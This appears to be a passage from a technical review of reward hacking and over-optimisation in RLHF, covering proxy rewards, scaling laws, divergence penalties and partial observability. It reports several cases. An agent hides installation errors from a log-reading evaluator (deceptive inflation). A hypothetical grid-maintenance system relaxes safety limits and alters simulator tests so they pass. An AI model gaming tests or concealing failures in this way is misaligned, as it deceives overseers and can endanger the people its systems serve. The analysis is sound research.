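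A learner can also get stuck even when the proxy gives the best answer the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, a common method that makes answers more likely in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the current average. If a poor answer starts out more likely than the best one, and the proxy gives it a mediocre but above-average reward, training makes the poor answer more common and the policy can stall near it. Rewarding the poor answer this way slows the learner down, whereas in the three-state example further training would never help, because staying put is the best policy under the proxy.

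### How feedback comes to mix means and ends

Designers sometimes deliberately reward the means to a goal, since frequent small rewards speed up learning. Human feedback can also reward the means, without anyone intending it, because people judge what they see partly by what they expect to happen next. Someone comparing two short extracts from chess games will probably prefer the one in which the opponent loses a queen, even though all they want is to win.

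The standard method of fitting a reward model assumes that a choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues analyze what happens if evaluators also count the value of the final state. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point. The reward at the starting point is the same for both, so it cancels, and the choice depends only on which next state the evaluator values more. With unlimited data that connect all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, the reward model would score the means only two points below the end, and the learner would stay at the means. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can cause the same failure.

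Some evidence suggests that people do judge this way. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments produced reward models that gave credit for future rewards. Marklund and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues (2015), who found that people often grade how good an action was rather than its immediate result.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar failure in a small simulated garden, where the learner should water every tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model gave credit whenever the learner entered a square with a tomato, and the learner stayed in one such square. The paper interprets this as a means mistaken for an end. A simpler explanation, which does not require evaluators to look ahead, would also fit. In many of the comparisons, the better option visited more tomato squares, so the data did not distinguish visiting many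 squares from visiting one repeatedly.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes fitting two functions to people's choices between clips, one for reward and one for the value they expect after a clip ends. In the paper's example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. An evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a move to the left. An earlier method, which assumes that evaluators understand the environment, would infer a large reward at the left edge. With two functions, the value function captures the mistaken belief and the reward stays correct.

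Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if people compare clips by imagining a consistent continuation of each, even a wrong one. Real evaluators may be less consistent, and the 2025 results imply that a small remaining mixture could still do serious harm.

### How much a safe objective must specify

These failures raise the question of how much information about people's preferences a designer would have to supply to make a proxy safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower limit for objectives that score outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. They count a result as catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold V, which lies between the value without the system and the much lower value from optimising an unrelated reward. For a highly capable agent to stay above the threshold, the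 proxy must satisfy

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v).

Here I is the number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy contains. The designer must supply at least about that many bits, whether as comparisons, code or written rules. The number v is the value from optimising an unrelated reward, plus half a standard deviation, and p is the *attainability* of outcomes: the probability that an agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome can do so, for whichever outcome is easiest. The function D measures how far apart the two values are:

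D(V, v) = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)).

D grows as v approaches zero. Roughly, it reflects the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome when safe outcomes are rare.

The factor 1/p arises because a safe outcome is useless if the agent cannot achieve it. Suppose p is 1/1,000, and imagine sorting all outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which is achievable. The agent will choose the achievable group's highest-scoring outcome on the proxy. Because the designer does not know which group is achievable, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in most of them. That takes roughly 1,000 times as much information as doing so for a single group.

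Marklund and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Many power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the system relaxes the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent system would be unlikely to get such changes accepted, so the danger increases with ability. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes of data, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

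The bound depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is then about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, a manageable amount of data. For D itself to reach terabytes, v would have to be smaller than one divided by 2 to the power of several trillion. Marklund and colleagues argue that v is close to zero in complex environments, but they have not measured v or p for any real system.

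Marklund and colleagues also show that, however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy containing no more than that number does better than having no system, provided it is optimised only to some limited degree. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that some of the uninformed policies the agent could start from are better than others. The law holds because a very slight push towards the proxy helps whenever the proxy correlates positively with the true reward among the starting policies. The recommender's early gains, from 16 to 20, have a similar explanation.

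"Limited capability" here means that the agent stays close to its starting behaviour, which designers can encourage with regularisation. The result guarantees that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but it does not show how to find them or how large the gain will be.

### Assumptions behind the bound

The basic theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. This is unrealistic, because reward models are useful only to the extent that they generalise. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The same formula holds, except that p is now the probability of achieving any outcome in a cluster.

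Marklund and colleagues argue that p, the probability that the agent can achieve at least one outcome in a cluster, would remain tiny because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. Their reply depends on that claim. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes, each achievable with probability 1/1,000. If they are all achievable together or not at all, p stays at 1/1,000. If they are independent, p rises to about 63%, and the factor 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. Real cases presumably lie between the two. The paper leaves generalisation between clusters, which is what designers mostly hope for, to future work.

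The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The designer therefore has to provide for outcomes that will never become possible, which accounts for the factor 1/p. Marklund and colleagues accept that this is a poor way to build a system and suggest that an agent could keep learning about people's preferences as it acts. Their bound does not cover such an agent, and they have not shown when continual learning would prevent a catastrophe.

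Finally, the agent in the theorem knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. Designers usually stop training well before a model reaches that maximum, then deploy it with frozen parameters, so it no longer learns from reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly optimising an objective when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, if training has made it good at pursuing the outcomes the proxy rewarded. They leave open the conditions under which a frozen model is safe, so one cannot infer from the bound how dangerous an ordinary deployed chatbot is.

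## How far a flawed reward can be optimised

Designers can stop training early or penalise the learner for moving away from its base policy, hoping to keep the early gains in true reward and avoid the later losses. Whether this works depends on where the true reward peaks and whether designers can find that point without knowing the true reward.

### How a search selects errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. The base policy produces n answers to a request, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change, and a larger n means stronger optimisation against the reward model.

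*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a language model that has three possible answers to a request, one of them rare. The proxy combines true quality with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the rare answer. Suppose the numbers are as follows.

| Answer | Share of the base policy's answers | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
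| Good | 49% | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.3 | 0.58 |

On the base policy's own answers, this proxy has a correlation of 0.85 with true quality and correctly ranks 92% of the pairs in which the answers differ. A single answer has an average quality of 0.64. Keeping the answer the proxy scores highest out of four raises that average to 0.74, mostly by replacing fair answers with good ones. But a set of 100 answers contains at least one bad answer 87% of the time, and the proxy then always scores a bad answer highest, so the average quality of the chosen answer falls to 0.37.

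A search for high scores favours errors that inflate the score, however rare they were to begin with. Training has the same effect, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it also determines where the reward model must extrapolate, because it changes which answers the model has to score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained against it kept apologising until the training collapsed.

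Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised learner may earn high proxy scores on new requests too, so testing it on them with the same reward model would not expose the problem.

### The rise and fall of the true score

To compare how far different learners have moved, researchers usually measure the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new policy π and the base policy π₀:

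KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the base policy seldom gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the three-answer example, always giving the good answer has a divergence of log(1/0.49), or 0.7 nats, and always giving the bad one has a divergence of log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats.

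Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI study. Collecting enough human judgements to trace whole curves would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" reward model, instead of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised language models against the proxies, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

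As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score over the base policy, the curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently, returning to the base level at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000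 answers, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so learners could gain more before the gold score declined. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve similar results, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be unsafe for the other.

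Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Regressional Goodhart does not explain the decline, they reason, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only slow the gold score's rise.

Their curves show how far a small reward model departs from a large one, and they acknowledge that the design leaves out another source of over-optimisation, people's own mistakes. Lambert describes some similar evidence from human data. Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second.

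### What later studies confirmed and changed

The pattern also appears in methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), and instead train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted results from these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for that exact formula.

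Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback delays the decline. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues cite later experiments by Wolf and colleagues that also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

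Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can improve on the base policy by more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

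where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Roughly, moving K nats from the base policy is like choosing the best of e^K random answers, and the best of many normal draws improves only slowly as their number grows. A limit of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2σ, and 8 nats at most 4σ.

The amount of feedback sets a similar limit on the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. Even if every answer were relevant to every request, 1,000 comparisons could support a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million could support at most 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that designers should raise the permitted divergence in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much feedback would then justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

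They tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, this peak grew in proportion to √(log M) with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.803 for √M. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but √(log M) was the better fit for the larger proxies. In either case, adding a lot of feedback brings only a small improvement.

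The theorem explains the early rise and the ceiling but not the fall. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, and optimising harder against such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. A fall requires a reward model that is confidently wrong about some answers. Aouad and colleagues also left two important tests for later work, one with human judgements and one with a language model that changes through training.

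How the true reward changes during optimisation depends on the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which the true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. Because the true reward can fall from the start, a designer cannot assume that early optimisation is safe.

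*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model against a flawed proxy, and the decline began almost immediately. The table shows three checkpoints from the first tenth of training.

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

These accuracies come from only 84 questions, so the individual steps are uncertain, but the result of the full training run is much clearer. On 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. Training software often records divergence per word fragment, not per answer, so the tiny divergences recorded here may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues'.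 Even so, a small divergence on a training dashboard does not guarantee that the model is safe.

### The geometry of the turning point

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward points in a fixed direction in the space of occupancy measures. The achievable occupancy measures fill a region with flat walls, because taking one action more often means taking others less often.

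In a two-dimensional example, x and y are how often a learner does each of two things, with x + 2y at most 6 and neither x nor y below zero. The proxy reward is x + y, and the true reward is y. The learner starts at (1, 1) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Position | Proxy (x + y) | True reward if it is y | True reward if it is x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
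| Reaches the wall (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| End (6, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In open space, the learner moves diagonally and both rewards rise. Both rewards always rise at first if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees (here it is 45) and the learner starts away from the walls. At (2, 2) the learner meets the wall and can then raise the proxy only by sliding along it, which increases x and reduces y, so the true reward falls to zero. With many dimensions, the learner meets one wall after another, and the true reward may start to fall at any of them.

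Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, the threshold is 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance in open space but by only 0.45 along the wall, so the learner stops at (2, 2), just before the true reward would fall.

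The table's last column shows how the rule can forgo true reward. A true reward of x is also 45 degrees from the proxy, and under that reward the learner should have continued to (6, 0). The rule has to stop the learner at the wall in both cases, because it guards against losses under every true reward within the permitted angle.

The researchers tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They created proxies by blending the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. That figure depends on their choice of environments and proxies, so it does not estimate how often real systems fail. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

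The rule depends on the designer's estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than estimated, the learner may do as badly as it would without the rule. Estimating occupancy measures in large environments also takes a lot of computation. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

### Why a low test error is not enough

High test accuracy does not guarantee that a reward model will avoid the decline, because accuracy depends on which answers designers test. The proxy with three answers ranked 92% of pairs correctly, yet the policy that maximises it gives the bad answer every time. That policy's *regret*, its shortfall from the best policy, is 0.5, the largest possible here. If the base policy gave the bad answer once in 10,000 times instead of once in 50, the proxy's test accuracy would exceed 99.9%. The policy that maximises the proxy would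 be just as bad, although finding it would take a harder search.

Testing a proxy reward on the base policy's answers weights each error by how often that answer occurs. If the optimised policy gives some answers up to 50 times as often as the base policy, the average error can be up to 50 times as large. An average error of 0.01 on the test therefore guarantees only that the average error after optimisation is at most 0.5.

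Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build their analysis in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* on a similar ratio. Their *coverage coefficient* is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's answers. It is about 2 for a policy that always gives the good answer and 50 for one that always gives the bad answer. The higher the coefficient, the more comparisons a designer needs to be confident in the policy's score.

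Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, likewise warn that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead if the learner's answers differ from those in the benchmark. They also prove that training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the learner is likely to produce. Their lower limit on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit ten times longer. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, some proxies gave better results than the ground-truth reward because they gave likely answers more widely spread scores. Choosing the reward model with the highest test accuracy may therefore be a mistake even when over-optimisation is not a concern.

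### Penalties for leaving the base policy

The usual penalty in RLHF is a multiple of the KL divergence, so that the learner maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

(This β is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves.) Lambert describes the penalty as a feature of most RLHF systems as of 2026.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had little benefit over stopping training sooner. At a given divergence from the starting policy, learners trained with the penalty reached higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty is a convenient way to limit the divergence, but the designer still has to choose the limit.

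Limiting the distance, measured by KL divergence, can also fail outright. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and examines how common very large errors are. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its large values become rare more slowly than any exponential decline. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

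Suppose the base policy gives an answer whose proxy reward is too high by a million once in a trillion times. A new policy could give such an answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave exactly like the base policy. Its average proxy reward would rise by 10, but its KL divergence from the base policy would be less than 0.0002 nats. If proxy rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. Users would see almost no difference, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 would be as good as before. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation brings no real improvement, not that it causes a disaster.

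Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, gradually weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably are not independent of the true reward. For instance, a reward model that overrates length makes larger errors on longer answers.

One study examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. It also searched for word sequences that the larger model would greatly overrate. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore do not seem to explain failures with these reward models. The result may not extend to rewards from other sources, since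 heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a capped reward can still rank answers wrongly.

Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence penalises rare answers too little. They recommend the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*, which equals the coverage coefficient minus 1. In the three-answer example, always giving the bad answer has a KL divergence of 3.9, about 5 times the 0.7 for always giving the good one. Its χ² divergence is 49, which is 47 times the 1.04 for always giving the good one. Huang and colleagues' method adds a χ² penalty to DPO by changing one line. They prove that it can match any policy that the comparisons cover well, even if the comparisons cover other policies badly. The training method therefore causes some over-optimisation, which designers could reduce without collecting more data.

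### A guaranteed improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² divergence to bound the loss for a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. If r is that correlation, their theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² term compares occupancy measures, so it covers the situations a learner reaches as well as the actions it takes. The theorem applies only if the learner never does anything the base policy never does.

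Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. The square root of 1 − 0.64 is 0.6. A policy that keeps half of the base policy's behaviour and drops the rest has a divergence of 1, so its true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. A policy that keeps only a tenth has a divergence of 9. The bound is then (1 − 1.8)/0.8, or −1.0, so the true reward may have fallen. Above a divergence of about 2.8, the bound no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen.

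Penalising changes in actions alone does not give this protection, because small changes can add up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took similar actions to the base policy, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone, with almost no exceptions, cannot guarantee an improvement in general. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that treats each answer as a single action, but it matters for AI agents that act over many steps.

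Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The χ² column uses occupancy measures, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
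| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With a χ² penalty, every learner scored higher than its base policy. The χ² penalty did much better than the usual KL penalty on actions for glucose control and the grid, but much of that advantage comes from comparing occupancy measures rather than actions. A KL penalty on occupancy also brought glucose control to −48.9, and a KL penalty on the situations reached gave the best result for pandemic policy, −10.24.

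For the chatbot, both penalties prevented the fall to 9.16, but the results do not show that χ² is better, because the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on the larger reward model that served as the true reward, because they found that a learner could exploit it too.

The results in the table are also for the best penalty strength, and finding it required the true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to guess the strength. The theorem suggests one for the χ² penalty, but calculating it requires the correlation r.

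### The price of staying close

The penalty that prevents large losses also prevents large gains. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with a χ² divergence of D from the base policy can improve on it by at most √D standard deviations on any reward, including the true one. At a divergence of 1, the improvement is therefore at most one standard deviation. When the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8, the theorem guarantees at most half of the maximum improvement.

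Limiting divergence from the base policy gives up more of the possible improvement when that policy is poor. In the traffic simulation, the χ² penalty achieved 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. For pandemic policy it achieved only 11%, because the best behaviour was far from the base policy. A limit on divergence therefore suits a designer who wants to refine a system that already works reasonably well, but not one who hopes the learner will discover something new.

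The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of the correlation. Suppose the proxy has gained one standard deviation at a divergence of 2. A correlation of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19 standard deviations, but if the correlation is really 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is −0.45. If designers estimate the correlation using evaluators who make the same mistakes as the proxy, the estimate will be too high, and the designers will allow the learner to move too far.

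## When evaluators cannot see what happened

Evaluators and proxies are often wrong in the same way because both rely on incomplete information. The people who judged the robot hand saw a flat image, and someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has usually not seen the web pages it was based on. Under this partial observability, evaluators have to guess what they did not see. Training then rewards whatever makes that guess favourable, whether or not the guess is right.

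### Learning how good behaviour looks

Lang and colleagues describe the process mathematically. The learner's actions lead to a course of events, s. The evaluator sees only an observation of it, o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind the observation. The evaluator then values the observation at its average return under that belief:

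apparent return of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is the true return of s. When choosing between two observations, the evaluator follows the usual S-shaped formula, but with apparent returns in place of true ones.

Standard RLHF leaves out the guessing step and treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If each course of events always produces the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons matches the apparent return apart from a constant, so the learner gets the policy that looks best on average. Lang and colleagues point out that DPO leads to the same policy, even though it has no separate reward model.

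An evaluator who knew the learner's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would avoid this problem, because their guesses would be right on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training also makes the policy harder to know, because the policy keeps changing. A log without errors may be good evidence of a clean run at first, but poor evidence once the learner has found a way to suppress errors.

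### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can guess too high or too low. The *overestimation error* of a course of events is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Write E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for the averages of these errors under a policy π. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a reference policy:

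- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher average apparent return. It looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower average true return. The evaluator underrates it less, but it does worse.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Explaining the work in detail for the full hour would give the adviser a more accurate impression of it but leave no time for planning. The definition of deceptive inflation depends only on what the evaluator believes and what actually happened, so it does not require an intention to deceive.

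Lang and colleagues prove that these two faults cover every case in which appearances lead training to a worse policy, provided that each course of events always produces the same observation. Compared with a policy that is truly best but does not look best, a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof needs only one identity. If J(π) is a policy's average true return and J_app(π) its average apparent return, then

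J_app(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_app and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, so E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. A rise in E⁺ with a higher J_app is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ with a lower J is overjustification.

The identity also limits how bad the best-looking policy can be. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that the extra error in this policy's favour must be at least as large as the true return it gives up. For example, a policy that is ten points worse than the truly best policy can look best only if the evaluator's error favours it over that policy by at least ten points.

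### When hiding an error pays

Lang and colleagues consider an AI agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards. The evaluator reads a log of the commands' output. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation does not appear in the log. A log that does not mention CUDA could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it stopped after installing the drivers. The evaluator's *suspicion* is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

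The table gives the returns when the evaluator counts a hidden failure as one point worse than a visible one.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 | −4.4 |
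| No attempt | Nothing | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. An agent that shows its errors has a true and apparent average return of 3.5. At 50% suspicion, an agent that hides them has a true average of 3 but an apparent average of 4.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation.

Training stops rewarding an agent for hiding errors when the evaluator rates a silent log below a visible error. If r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, this happens when the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a silent log conceals a failure exceeds 5/(5 + r). With r at 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who was 80% sure that a silent log concealed a failure would still be training the agent to conceal failures, because the other possibility, that the agent sensibly stopped, is so much better than a visible failure.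 Raising r to 5 lowers the threshold to 50%, and raising it to 20 lowers the threshold to 20%. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly at the predicted threshold.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always solve the problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, since a visible attempt averages −2.5. But at 90% suspicion, the evaluator scores stopping at −4.4, so the agent learns to make the attempt visibly to show that it is not hiding one, which is called overjustification. At suspicions below 83%, it learns to attempt the installation and hide any failure. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below a third, standard RLHF cannot find the best policy at any level of suspicion. Hiding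 errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same silent log as stopping, and a successful installation is visible.

In a second example, by contrast, the log reports only errors by default. The agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for it. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent may have installed it successfully or never tried. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. A success without the long log is worth 6, a success with it 5, Python alone 1 and a failure 0. If the installation works half the time, the best policy is to install NumPy without the long log. But if the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a log with no mention of NumPy means success, the agent looks best to the evaluator by skipping NumPy. Below 30%, it looks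 best by producing the long log. Standard RLHF therefore never settles on the best policy.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

In these examples, the designer wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. A more careful designer could model what the evaluator saw. Lang and colleagues ask how much this would help in the best case, where the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons.

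Even then, the comparisons determine only the apparent return of each observation, which is an average over the courses of events that might lie behind it. Two different sets of true returns can have the same averages, and the evaluator would then give identical feedback under both. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the true returns that meets two conditions: some change in the rewards for individual situations would produce it, and it averages to zero, under the evaluator's beliefs, for every observation. In their notation, the ambiguity is

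ker B ∩ im Γ,

where the matrix B turns true returns into apparent ones and Γ turns rewards for individual situations into returns. Their theorem states that a set of returns fits the feedback if and only if it differs from the truth by a member of this set, plus a constant.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and both kinds of success are worth 11. Suppose the evaluator thinks a logged success is equally likely to be either kind. Returns of 31 for a success with errors suppressed and −9 for one without also average 11, so they fit the feedback as well as the true returns do. A learner that optimised these returns would suppress errors every time. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some returns that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

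There is no ambiguity when the only change that meets both conditions is zero. This is true when the evaluator sees everything, and also in the NumPy example. If stopping immediately is worth 0, comparisons between unambiguous logs show that a visible failure is worth one point less than stopping instead, and that installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy is worth 0. Stopping after Python must therefore be worth 1. The silent log can come from either this outcome or a quiet success, in proportions the designer knows, so the designer can work out that a quiet success is worth 6. Random noise in what the evaluator sees also need not cause ambiguity, if the evaluator accounts for it correctly.

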